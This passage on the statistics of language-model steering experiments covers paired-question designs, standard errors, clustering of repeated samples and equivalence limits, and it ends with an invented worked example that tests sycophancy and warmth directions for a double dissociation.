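They can manage with far fewer if they give the model the same questions with and without steering. Some questions are harder than others, and this adds noise when the two conditions use different questions. With the same questions in both, the difficulty cancels out, and only the answers that change matter. If b is the share of answers that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right, the standard error is:

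SE = √([b + c − (b − c)²] / n)

Suppose steering turns 5 per cent of answers from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points and the interval runs from −2.3 to +2.3, so the experiment now passes. It could pass with about 300 questions if the observed difference were 0, but it would need about 950 for an 80 per cent chance of passing. The researchers should report b and c, the numbers of answers that change in each direction, as well as the difference, because opposite changes can cancel out.

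Asking new questions gives more information than repeating the same ones. Suppose 500 answers consist of 20 answers to each of 25 questions, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5. For estimating the average score, they give as much information as 500 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 48 independent answers. Buchan's experiment used 20 trials per statement, and Buchan acknowledges that repeated samples are not independent observations across inputs.

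The limit on cross-effects should depend on the size of the target effect. A cross-effect of 3 points is minor if the target changed by 30 points, but not if it changed by 4. With a target effect of 15 points, a limit of 3 allows a cross-effect up to a fifth as large. The researchers can use the random directions to check whether the limit is realistic. If most of them change warmth by 4 points, even a perfectly specific sycophancy direction may exceed the limit. In that case, the researchers should use a weaker push or a more stable measure.

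### A result that almost passes

Suppose the researchers test sycophancy and warmth with 1,000 questions for each behaviour, use the same questions in every condition, and get these invented results:

| Effect | Change in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy direction on sycophancy | +15.0 | +12.5 to +17.5 |
| Sycophancy direction on warmth | +1.0 | −0.6 to +2.6 |
| Warmth direction on warmth | +15.0 | +12.5 to +17.5 |
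| Warmth direction on sycophancy | +1.5 | −0.1 to +3.1 |

The interaction contrast is 27.5 points, and neither cross-effect differs significantly from 0. This would count as a double dissociation by the usual standards of the steering literature.

By the stricter standard, the result is only half of a double dissociation. The whole interval for the sycophancy direction's effect on warmth is within 3 points of 0, so that half meets the standard. The warmth direction's effect on sycophancy could be as large as 3.1 points, so that half is undecided. This doesn't show that the warmth direction affects sycophancy, but the researchers need more questions before they can say that it doesn't. They should decide how many in advance, since adding questions until the interval fits would make the test too easy to pass.

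Both target effects and both equivalence tests must succeed, so researchers need no further correction for multiple tests unless they try many layers and claim success if any layer passes.
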